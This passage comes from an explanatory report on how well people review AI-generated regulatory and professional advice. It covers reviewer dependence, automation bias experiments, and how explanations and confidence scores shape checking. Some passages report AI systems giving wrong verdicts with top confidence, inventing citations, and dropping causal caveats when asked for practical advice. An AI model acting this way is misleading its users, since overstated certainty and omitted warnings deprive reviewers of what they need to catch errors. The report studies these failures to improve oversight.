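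The paradox probably holds for some tasks but not others. Tan observes that AI is useful where an output is hard to produce but easy to check. A table of filing deadlines with a link to each rule fits that description, while a list of everything a firm must do before it sells a drug does not. Williams sets out what a lawyer can do when verification takes a lot of work: turn down the task, do it without the tool, use the tool only for the parts she can check, verify everything anyway, or verify what she can and accept the remaining risk. The last option is the easiest way to get a signature, but the record does not show the risk that remains.

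### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

Adding a second reviewer can raise a low detection rate, but usually by less than the reviewers' individual miss rates imply. If two people each miss 10 per cent of errors and work independently, together they should miss only 1 per cent. Reviewers are rarely independent, however, because the second often sees the first one's approval, has similar training with similar gaps, and knows that somebody else has looked.

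Slides on the website of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describe a patient who received 2,700 units of radiation instead of 1,800 because staff forgot to change a piece of equipment during treatment. The clinic responded by having a physician, a physicist and a nurse all check each dose. According to the slides, the extra checkers in this remedy add relatively little because "people rely on one another", especially when failures are rare.

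Replacing the second person with a second AI system does not remove the problem. Tan cites research on more than 350 language models that found substantially correlated errors, even between models from different companies. The correlations were high among the larger and more accurate models.

Nuclear engineers have a standard way to allow for this kind of dependence. It comes from THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttmann set out in their 1983 *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives the formulas. The formulas start with p, the probability that someone would fail at a task independently, and raise it according to how closely the task depends on an earlier one that has already gone wrong. For a second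 reviewer, p is the share of errors that person would miss alone. The last two columns apply the formulas to the 40 wrong answers, with two reviewers who would each miss 10 per cent when working alone.

| Dependence | Chance that the second reviewer misses what the first missed | With p = 10% | Errors that pass both, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 10% | 0.4 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 14.5% | 0.6 |
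| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 23% | 0.9 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 55% | 2.2 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 4 |

Under high dependence, the second reviewer misses more than half of what the first one missed, and more than five times as many errors get through as under independence. When reviewers are weak, adding a second one helps little in either case. Two reviewers who each catch 30 per cent of errors would let through about 20 of the 40 under independence and 24 under high dependence.

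These formulas are engineering assumptions. Each of the middle three is a weighted average of the failure probability under independence and certain failure, giving certain failure a weight of 5, 14 or 50 per cent. Yang and Park point out that the handbook gave no documented basis for these weights and recommended revising them when data became available, but that engineers have used them unchanged for more than forty years. Their first estimates, from student operators on a reactor simulator, range from 20 to 100 per cent for eight pairs of actions. Each estimate comes from at most sixteen trials and one or two double failures, and concerns successive steps by one operator rather than reviews by two people. The formulas are useful as a warning against multiplying two miss rates together, but much less useful for forecasting.

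### What hospitals found

Hospitals provide better evidence, because many of them require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the research and found too little evidence that two checks led to fewer errors than one. It found only three studies that reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from "primed" ones, in which the first nurse shares information with the second.

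*Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) reports on her team's study of 298 nurses giving more than 5,100 doses at a children's hospital. Policy required independent double-checks for nearly 70 per cent of the doses. Nurses almost always did a second check, but it was independent in only 1 per cent of cases and primed in about 93 per cent. Where the policy applied, the error rate was almost the same with a double-check (72 per 100 doses) as without one (71). The study shows that primed checks did not help, but it cannot show whether independent checks would have helped. Where a second check was optional, doses that got one had somewhat fewer errors, perhaps because nurses asked for it when they were unsure.

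Her team then ran a randomised simulation with 82 nurses and planted errors, in which the second check really was independent. Single nurses caught 66 per cent of the errors and pairs caught 78 per cent. If the two nurses' misses had been unrelated, pairs would have caught about 89 per cent. THERP's high-dependence formula gives 77 per cent, close to the actual result. The match may be partly luck, since the trial's margins of error allow for noticeably more or less dependence. Some planted errors were probably harder to catch than others, which would make two nurses' misses coincide more often even if neither influenced the other.

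The average combines very different results for experienced and less experienced nurses. Experienced nurses caught 83 per cent in pairs and 63 per cent alone. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 67 per cent in pairs and 73 per cent alone, a difference that could be due to chance. No THERP formula allows a pair to do worse than one person, because the method assumes that the first reviewer works just as hard when a colleague will check after them. Westbrook thinks reviewers become less vigilant because of "social loafing", the tendency to put less effort into a shared task.

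People can check a step and still miss the error in it. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that reached the simulated patient although nurses could have stopped them at the double-check. In 14 of these cases, the two nurses had checked the step that was wrong.

Hospital detection rates probably overstate how many errors reviewers would catch in regulatory work, because a checker can compare a dose with a written order in a few minutes, while regulatory advice may have no such reference. The finding about priming seems likely to apply to regulatory work too, because in an ordinary sign-off the reviewer starts by reading the AI's answer. To check independently, the reviewer would have to answer the question before seeing the AI's answer, which would take about as much work as not using AI.

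Westbrook wants hospitals to drop the mandatory second check and let nurses decide when one is needed. She estimates that the check takes about 300 nursing hours a day at one children's hospital, and cites an American intensive care unit that ended the requirement and saw no rise in errors or deaths over 40 months. The break-even rule also supports selective checking. If an AI is wrong 4 per cent of the time and the first reviewer catches 90 per cent of its errors, only 0.4 per cent of answers are still wrong when they reach the second reviewer. Under high dependence, the second reviewer catches 45 per cent of those, so another ten-minute check is worthwhile only if an error would cost more than about $32,000, twenty times the threshold for the first check.

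## How reviewers come to accept wrong advice

Nurses checking alone in Westbrook's simulation missed a third of the planted errors, although checking doses was part of their job. Psychologists have studied such misses since computers became common in cockpits, and they describe a process in which each step can seem reasonable to the person taking it.

Suppose a payroll manager at an American firm asks an AI system how long she must keep payroll records, and it answers two years. Federal wage law requires three years for payroll records and two for time cards and some other supporting records. The manager has to confirm the answer before the firm shreds anything.

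### From advice to acceptance

She sees the AI's answer before she has formed her own. She then judges whether "two years" sounds right, which is easier than finding the period herself, and it does sound right. A study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives an idea of how strongly a first suggestion can influence a reviewer. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

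When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of the images correctly and very experienced ones 82 per cent. When it was wrong, they rated 20 and 46 per cent correctly, respectively. Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was correct, so an employer who watched these radiologists work with a reliable system could not have told the stronger reviewers from the weaker.

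Next, the payroll manager pays less attention to the advice, because there is other work to do and most of it comes without a suggested answer. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated system. They found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and practice alone did not overcome it. Researchers had usually treated automation bias separately, as a fault in decision-making. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that the two overlap, because a person who follows wrong advice has often not paid enough attention to the evidence against it.

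The payroll manager may never open the regulations, or she may open them and discount what she finds. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 study of software that warns doctors about prescribing errors, cites research in which people who verified less made more commission errors. It also describes a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people follow the automation even after calling up information that proves it wrong. The manager could easily do this with the federal rules, because the section on two-year records comes directly after the section on three-year records. Someone looking for "two years" will find it and may stop reading.

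The payroll manager confirms the answer, and nothing happens. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, accepting advice many times without incident makes a person less attentive the next time, while a failure with noticeable consequences makes them more attentive. The prescribing study concludes from earlier research that very accurate automation increases the rate of automation bias, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as an AI system improves. The payroll manager's mistake may stay hidden until an investigator asks for a record from the third year, and by then she will have confirmed many other answers.

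### The flight-simulator experiments

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published the founding experiment on automation bias in 1999, and Skitka's report to NASA gives the details. The experiment put 80 students in a simple flight simulator. Each used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took constant attention, while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

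The eight trials lasted about eight minutes each and included 100 events in total. The aid was silent at six of these events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41 per cent) of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 (3 per cent) for students without an aid. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 (65 per cent) of its six wrong instructions. Only one of these students followed none of the six, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

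Even so, students did better overall with the aid, responding correctly to 89 of the 100 events, against 84 without it. The report's averages can be split by whether the aid worked. On the 88 events where it did, students with the aid got 83 right and students without it got 72. On the 12 where it failed, students with the aid got between five and six right, while the others got nearly all of them. The totals would have given an airline good reason to install the aid, but a confirmation step is meant for events like those 12, on which students did far worse with the aid than without it.

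The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting the share of events it announced at 81 per cent when the true figure was 94 per cent, so blind faith does not explain the result. Those who agreed more strongly that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds, with a stronger correlation for commission errors (0.66) than for omission errors (0.44). They answered that question after the trials, so some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

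Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the gap between the two groups "should set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. By then, Skitka and her colleagues had repeated the task with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. The students followed about half of the wrong instructions and missed just under a third of the unannounced events. Pairs did no better than individuals.

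A 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt covered 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and human-computer interaction. According to Ethical Psychology (2026), a blog that summarises the review, wrong advice from clinical decision support raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent in relative terms. For example, if clinicians would get 20 of 100 cases wrong on their own, wrong advice on all 100 would raise that number to about 25. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* reports, from the same review, that clinicians gave up their own correct decision for wrong advice in 6 to 11 per cent of cases.

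These effects are smaller than the 65 per cent in the flight simulator, but they measure clinicians giving up correct decisions they had already made. The students had not yet made a decision when the aid gave its instruction. A payroll manager who asks an AI system because she does not know the answer is in the same position as the students.

### Whether being answerable helps

A signature makes a named person answerable for the advice, which might lead that person to check it more carefully. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this idea in another simulator experiment, published in 2000. Students who were held accountable for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors.

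The effect was not significant when Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on professional pilots in a more realistic simulator. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis of the data. Feeling accountable may have made these pilots more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable. Imposing accountability may also have had little effect because professional pilots already feel accountable.

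*Check the box!* reports an experiment on software that screens job applicants, a task closer to office work. Participants verified more when they were told about the system's possible errors, but not when they were told that they were responsible for the decision. The researchers had not expected the second result.

Sign-off resembles imposed accountability more than felt accountability, because reviewers sign to meet the firm's procedure. On this evidence, a signature may identify someone to blame without making that person much more likely to find the error. The student result leaves open the possibility that reviewers might do better if the firm held them accountable for whether the advice was right, and not just for whether they signed on time.

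### A trial with planted errors

Most of this research concerns systems that issue alerts or short instructions. A language model can write a paragraph of reasons for a wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the studies it found had not directly tested whether such explanations make automation bias worse.

However, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of language-model advice with planted errors. In the summer of 2025, the team recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary reference sources. They could also consult recommendations from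 ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, but did not have to use them.

Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received a set with deliberate errors in three of the six. Assessors who did not know which group a doctor belonged to then scored the diagnoses, the evidence offered for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9 per cent, compared with 73.3 per cent for those with partly wrong advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about 8 to 20.

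The average of 73.3 per cent includes three cases in which the advice was sound. If the second group did as well as the first on those, it must have averaged about 62 per cent on the three with errors, a drop of 23 points. The same calculation for the doctors' first-choice diagnosis, where the groups scored 90.5 and 76.1 per cent, also gives about 62 per cent. That would mean the doctors still reached the right diagnosis in most of the cases where the AI's advice was wrong, and so did better than the students given wrong instructions by the simulator. But these estimates rest on only 22 doctors, with three altered cases each.

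Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the ordinary effect of wrong information. A doctor who receives a false laboratory result will also diagnose less accurately, but that isn't evidence of a bias towards laboratories. An experiment demonstrates automation bias only if it shows that people defer to advice because a machine gave it, or that they neglect evidence they would otherwise have used.

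A control group could separate the two explanations if it received the same wrong recommendations, word for word, but believed that a human colleague wrote them. If these doctors do just as badly, the source of the advice is not what misled them. Qazi and colleagues compared wrong advice with good advice, so part of the 14-point gap may be help that the group given wrong advice missed, rather than harm it suffered. The percentages above for Dratsch's radiologists have the same limitation, since they compare wrong suggestions with correct ones. A group with no advice would help separate the harm from the missed help.

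The objection is weaker against the simulator experiment, at least for omission errors. When the aid failed to report an event, it gave the students no false information. They missed events that students without an aid almost always noticed, on instruments they knew to be accurate. But a human lookout who failed to report an event might have had the same effect, and Skitka's team did not test that.

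Reviewers may accept wrong advice because they are especially deferential to machines, or because they are poor at spotting plausible mistakes from any source. Either way, a firm would count the same number of missed mistakes, but it should respond differently. Reminding reviewers that a machine wrote the text may help with the first problem but will do little for the second. In the second case, mistakes in memos from junior staff would get through in much the same way, so replacing the AI with a person who made as many mistakes would not make the firm safer.

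### Evidence that physicians did not use

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians learn from experience which advice to trust, in two online experiments with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one after another. An AI system had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and learned at once whether the patient had recovered.

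The patients' labels had no bearing on their recovery. In the first experiment, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. In the second, 70 per cent recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each kind of patient from 0 to 100. The correct rating is the difference between the two recovery rates.

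| Experiment | AI's label | Patients given the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works (70% against 20%) | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Drug works (70% against 20%) | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51 | 50 |
| Drug useless (70% against 70%) | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Drug useless (70% against 70%) | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

Following the labels limited what the physicians could learn. In the first experiment they treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, leaving about three untreated for comparison. But lack of data cannot fully explain their ratings of the drug. In the second experiment they treated about 11 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients and left 19 untreated. With a 70 per cent recovery rate, the average physician would have seen about eight of the 11 treated patients and 13 of the 19 untreated patients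 recover. This was a fair comparison that showed no benefit, yet the physicians still rated the drug near the middle of the scale.

In the first experiment, Vinas and colleagues also measured the physicians' attitudes to AI and how reliable they thought this system was. Neither significantly affected how often the physicians gave the drug. A firm that chose its most sceptical employee as reviewer might therefore gain less than it hoped, although the measures were self-reported.

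Here too, the AI label may not explain the results. In an earlier version of the experiment, with internet volunteers instead of physicians, Vinas and colleagues did not explicitly describe the classification as coming from an AI system, and the results followed the same pattern. Because the two versions used different people, the comparison can't replace a proper control group, but it fits what Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would predict. The physicians also had no medical history or other information to draw on, and were not told in the instructions whether anyone had tested the classification system. Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying the results to real medical decisions.

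The physicians in these experiments saw the result of every decision within seconds, which is much better feedback than a compliance reviewer gets. A firm that wrongly believes it may sell a product without a licence may see only sales until an inspector arrives. If it takes months without trouble as a sign that the advice was sound, it is making a mistake like that of the physicians who credited a useless drug with recoveries that would have happened anyway. A firm that always follows the AI's advice also never finds out what would have happened otherwise.

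### Cognitive surrender

The largest of the recent experiments gave short puzzles to members of the public. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave of the Wharton School adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but the correct answer is five.

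Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered these and similar questions. Some worked without AI, while others could choose to consult a chatbot, and did so on more than half of the questions. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some questions and wrong on others. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. People also became more confident after using it, even when it had misled them.

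Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, which they define as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own intuition or reasoning. They distinguish it from offloading, in which someone hands over a defined task but keeps control of the judgement, as when an accountant uses a calculator. The accuracy figures alone are not enough to tell which of the two took place, because anyone who relies on an adviser, for whatever reason, will do better when the adviser is right and worse when it is wrong, as the students in the flight simulator did.

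Relying on the chatbot could be sensible. Access to it raises accuracy by 25 points when it is right and lowers it by 15 when it is wrong, so average accuracy improves as long as the chatbot is right more than 37.5 per cent of the time. Most people would expect better than that from a chatbot in 2026. But the reviewer in a sign-off procedure has a different job from the puzzle-solver. The firm already has the AI's answer and is paying for the chance that a person will notice when it is wrong.

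Unlike Qazi's trial, these experiments had a group with no AI, so the 15-point loss means that wrong advice left people less accurate than having no AI at all. They did not have a group that received the same answers from a human adviser. One later experiment added time pressure, and the other added immediate feedback and payment for correct answers. Both changes affected how well people did overall, but wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered accuracy in each experiment. People who trusted AI more surrendered more often, as did those who scored lower on fluid intelligence or on "need for cognition", which is how much someone enjoys hard thinking. The link with trust seems to conflict with the finding that physicians' attitudes to AI made no detectable difference, but the physicians were a much smaller group working on a different task.

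### What carries over to regulatory work

A search of preprints since mid-2025 found no comparable experiments with lawyers. The search was narrow and did not cover tax preparers or compliance staff, so such experiments may exist. The current evidence on lawyers is mostly argument and incident reports. Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026), in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, argues that fluent, human-sounding output encourages lawyers to rely on generative AI too much, and recommends strong restraint in using it for legal work. Her examples include a federal judge in New Jersey who withdrew an opinion in July 2025 after it was found to contain invented quotations and misdescribed rulings. Such incidents show that errors get through, but not whether the reviewer trusted the text, which would be automation bias, or was in a hurry or never read it, which would not.

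An experiment on financial reporting is closer to regulated work. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla varied whether advice came from a person or an algorithm, whether participants knew that the source had a high but imperfect record, and whether the decision concerned a company's operations or its financial reports. Qazi's trial had no human adviser for comparison. The experiment also builds on research that found the opposite of automation bias, with people punishing an algorithm more harshly than a person for the same mistake. The researchers reasoned that reporting decisions carry more accountability, so people would examine the advice more critically and an algorithm's known imperfections would count against it. If the same holds for regulatory advice, some compliance staff will reject good AI answers while their colleagues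 accept bad ones.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, say that the size and persistence of automation bias vary with the task, the interface and the degree of accountability. A percentage measured in a cockpit or a hospital therefore can't safely be used as the detection rate for a compliance department. The general pattern, that wrong advice makes people less accurate than they would otherwise be, is more likely to carry over, because it has appeared among students and professionals, and with simple alerts as well as language models.

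The students could check the aid by glancing at a gauge, but they missed its wrong instructions most of the time. A compliance reviewer usually has more time, but if people skip or misread a one-second check, they are probably no more diligent about one that takes half an hour.

The experiments may also overstate how well reviewers catch errors, because the AI systems they used failed so often. The simulator's aid failed at 12 of 100 events, 12 of the 40 suggestions shown to radiologists were wrong, and half of Qazi's doctors received three wrong recommendations out of six. Someone who sees that many mistakes has good reason to become suspicious. At an error rate of 4 per cent, a payroll manager who confirms one answer each working day would see a wrong one about every five weeks, and might not recognise any of them as wrong.

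These experiments also gave people little reason to want the AI to be right. The students gained nothing from a false alarm, and the radiologists had no stake in a particular rating. But a business owner who asks whether she may start selling next week would like the answer to be yes, and under user sign-off she is also the person who confirms it.

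## How the wording of the advice changes the review

A business owner who asks an AI system whether she may start selling next week might get a bare "yes", or a "yes" with three paragraphs of reasons, a confidence score, a link to a regulation or a reminder to consult a lawyer. These additions do not change whether the answer is right, but they can change how closely she or anyone else checks it.

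### Reasons

Explanations give a reviewer more to check, but Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that they also made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations could reduce reliance on wrong answers if they made checking the answer easier than doing the task alone. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites both effects as background to its own study of AI reviewers.

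A field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures, supports the first of these findings. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people screen 48 proposals. According to the D^3 Institute at Harvard, 72 of them were experts and 156 were not. Some screeners worked without AI, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. The researchers compared the screeners' 3,002 decisions with those of a separate expert panel.

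The rationales made screeners more likely to follow the AI, especially when it recommended rejection, but did not improve their decisions. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version of the paper, which says that the rationales suppressed "productive overrides", cases in which a screener rightly overrules the AI. Screeners who saw rationales turned down more proposals that the panel would have advanced. In 2025 the researchers reported that both groups with AI did better than the group without it, but in the newer version only the group that saw recommendations without rationales did better.

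In this experiment, a recommendation counted as wrong if the panel disagreed with it, and nobody knows which ventures would have succeeded. The screeners also had no rulebook to check. A firm that asks about its legal duties often has one, so a reviewer can test a reason such as "the rule exempts firms with fewer than ten employees" by reading the rule.

Explanations worked much better in an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compares four ways of presenting an AI's answer. In the table, "recovered" means that participants answered correctly when the AI was wrong.

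| What participants saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The answer with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| The answer with an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The answer with a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

These figures imply that the AI was right on 60 per cent of the questions. Participants who saw only its answers would have done better by copying them all, while those who also saw the language model's explanations did better than the AI. If the recovery rates applied to 40 wrong answers from a compliance tool, reviewers would correct 19 with explanations and 11 without.

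An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so participants could check each step of an explanation against the question's text. This may be why *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found a benefit where the innovation study did not. It also fits the 2023 finding about easy checking. Regulatory advice can resemble either task. A reviewer can check a filing deadline against the rule that sets it, but if the advice says a firm's safety measures are "adequate", she may have little besides the AI's argument to judge it by.

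More persuasive writing does not seem to help people judge AI advice. In a large experiment reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made no meaningful difference to accuracy compared with the AI's prediction alone, however persuasive they were. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive versions may have made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

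The effect of wording also depends on the reader's expertise. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes an experiment on diagnosing skin disease. People without medical training trusted a language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong, and found vague or generic ones more convincing. Wrong assistance did not mislead the clinicians. DHInsights reports that explanations did not make physicians significantly more accurate than the AI's prediction alone did, but brought their confidence closer to their performance. A vague explanation might therefore do the most harm under user sign-off, where the reader may lack the knowledge to see what is missing.

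An explanation can also make reviewers suspicious for the wrong reason. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes research in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override an AI's recommendation when the explanation highlighted gender instead of factors relevant to the task. These overrides were no more accurate than the others. A firm that counts overrides as evidence of careful review could therefore record more of them without catching more errors.

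### Permission and prohibition

The MIT Solve screeners deferred most to recommendations to reject. The closest regulatory equivalent is advice that a firm may not do something, or must do more before it can. If that advice is wrong, the firm loses time or sales. Wrongly permissive advice can be worse, since it may lead a firm to sell an unlicensed product, but the experiment provides less evidence about how explanations affect the review of such advice. According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an account of the study by the technology firm Okoone, the researchers suggest that explanations may suit compliance screening, where an organisation may prefer to err on the side of caution.

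AI reviewers have the opposite weakness. Liu and Gao gave language models computer code to inspect for security flaws, along with notes that supposedly came from an analysis tool. Notes that falsely claimed a safety check was present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. Notes that falsely claimed a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models often looked for the check and found it.

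A firm that uses a second AI system to review "you do not need a licence" might run into the same problem, although code and law differ. Liu and Gao could not reliably reduce the models' deference by changing the instructions. Checking each note against the code in a separate step, and then showing the model which notes were false, raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 percentage points for one model. The gain for another model was smaller and not statistically significant. The equivalent for regulatory advice would be to check the claim about the licence against the licensing rules before asking whether the advice as a whole is sound.

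### Stated confidence

A confidence score would save reviewers time if they could safely skip the answers with high scores. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* tested three AI systems in early 2026 on 60 cases in Indian contract law, adapted from the facts of established cases with names and dates removed. Each system had to give a verdict, a legal authority and a confidence score from 1 to 10. The researchers counted a high-confidence error when the verdict was wrong and the score was 9 or 10, and calculated the rate as

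high-confidence errors ÷ all cases × 100

| System | Wrong verdicts out of 60 | High-confidence errors | High-confidence error rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 7 | 4 | 6.7% | 9.4 |
| Perplexity (Sonar) | 14 | 9 | 15.0% | 8.8 |
| Meta AI | 19 | 19 | 31.7% | 9.1 |

All 19 of Meta AI's wrong verdicts had a confidence score of at least 9. A reviewer who checked only verdicts scored below 9 would have found none of those errors, 5 of Perplexity's 14 and 3 of ChatGPT's 7. Average confidence was also a poor guide to which system to trust, since Meta AI had higher average confidence than Perplexity but was wrong more often.

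The rates in the table cover all 60 cases, so Meta AI's 31.7 per cent is not its error rate on new law alone, although the paper's conclusion could be read that way. Ten of the cases concerned India's 2018 amendments to its rules on enforcing contracts. ChatGPT got 70 per cent of these right and 92 per cent of the other 50, Perplexity 60 and 80 per cent, and Meta AI 50 and 72 per cent. The gap was similar for all three, but ten cases are too few to measure it well.

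In one of these cases, the courts had not settled whether the amendments applied to older contracts. The Supreme Court had ruled on this in 2022 but later recalled its judgment. Meta AI treated the question as settled and rated its confidence at 10. The test encouraged such an answer, because the researchers told each system to act as a senior judge and demanded a definitive verdict. A compliance officer who insists on a "yes or no" may get the same false certainty.

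The wording of a request for advice can also lead a model to omit warnings it would otherwise give. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on business statistics that showed a correlation but not its cause. The models pointed out this problem in 92 to 100 per cent of answers when the question was framed as academic, but in only 7 to 18 per cent when it asked for practical advice. A short request to reconsider the judgement in terms of causal relationships restored the warning in at least 71 per cent of cases.

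Okumura's experiment was about causes, not legal duties, but firms usually ask for regulatory advice as a practical question, such as "what should we file?" If the model answers without a caveat, it might still give one if the reviewer asked how certain the law is. Asking takes little effort, but the question also signals what kind of answer she wants, so a new caveat does not prove that the first answer was wrong.

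Showing a model's uncertainty may make people trust all of its answers less. In the LSAT experiment, participants who saw probabilities corrected more of the AI's errors than those who saw only answers, but they also rejected more of its correct answers. Both rates rose by 7.5 percentage points, and overall accuracy was slightly lower. If the same shift occurred at a firm whose AI gave 960 right answers and 40 wrong ones, reviewers would catch 3 more errors and wrongly reject 72 more right answers.

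In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, 404 participants answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. First-person hedges like the one in the title made participants less likely to agree with the AI and more accurate overall. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Even with the first-person wording, participants accepted some wrong answers.

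### Disclaimers and citations

A hedge can apply to one claim, while a standard disclaimer appears under every answer. The evidence on general warnings is mixed. In the job-screening experiment in *Check the box!*, participants verified more after learning that the system could make errors. But Skitka's students followed 65 per cent of the wrong instructions from their flight simulator's aid, even though they knew it could fail.

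Even if a disclaimer makes reviewers more careful, it doesn't help them choose which answers to check. Suppose 40 of 1,000 answers are wrong and a reviewer has time to examine 100 closely. If all 1,000 carry the same warning and she picks at random, she will examine about four wrong ones. If the system instead flags 100 doubtful answers and 20 of them are wrong, she can examine all 20. The flag helps only if it identifies errors better than chance, which Meta AI's confidence scores did not.

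A citation gives the reviewer something to check, but the AI may have invented it, or the source may not support the claim. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* reports a survey of 380 Indian law students, 79 per cent of whom had seen an AI fabricate a case citation. Those who had seen several fabrications rated how often they checked citations at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had seen none. Seeing fabrications may have made students more careful, but students who check more often will also find more fabrications. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it did not test whether a citation makes readers more or less likely to check.

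Giving an AI system access to sources is not enough either. Perplexity searches the web before it answers, yet it got 14 of the 60 cases wrong. In one, it invented a seven-day period for a seller to fix a breach, although the statute requires at least 30 days' written notice. A link to the exact subsection would have let a reviewer see the mistake within a minute or two, while a link to the whole Act would have made her find the passage herself. A link to a web page that repeated the seven-day figure could have made her more confident in it.

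### Asking instead of answering

A model can also withhold its answer and ask questions that make the user think. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organisation that studies how people make decisions, compared this approach with giving advice in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). It gave British and American adults everyday problems designed to bring out common biases. One group had no AI, and another could consult a chatbot if they wished. The other two groups had to send the chatbot at least one message before answering. The chatbot gave advice to one of these groups, and was instructed to withhold answers and encourage reflection in the other.

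Advice generally worked better than reflection. In one problem, a club had booked a nonrefundable hotel room for its meeting and then learned that it could use a better room for free. People without AI were 29 percentage points more likely to keep the hotel room when the club had paid $300 than when it had paid $30. Advice reduced this gap to 16 points, while the reflective chatbot made no significant difference. In another problem, a taxi driver took the more reliable route but arrived late through bad luck. The late arrival increased the share of people who would switch to the worse route by 32 points without AI but only 10 points with advice. The effect was significantly smaller with advice than with the reflective chatbot.

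However, the advice was mostly good, so these results show how much people gain from a helpful answer but little about whether they notice a bad one. BIT found that the chatbot reasoned poorly on one problem. Its advice was meant to counter the "decoy effect", in which an inferior option makes a similar but better one look more attractive, but it made the effect larger. BIT does not report such an increase for the reflective version. A question might do less damage than an answer when the model is wrong, but one problem is weak evidence.

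Many participants gave up before the end.

| Group | Started | Finished | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,301 | 1,225 | 6% |
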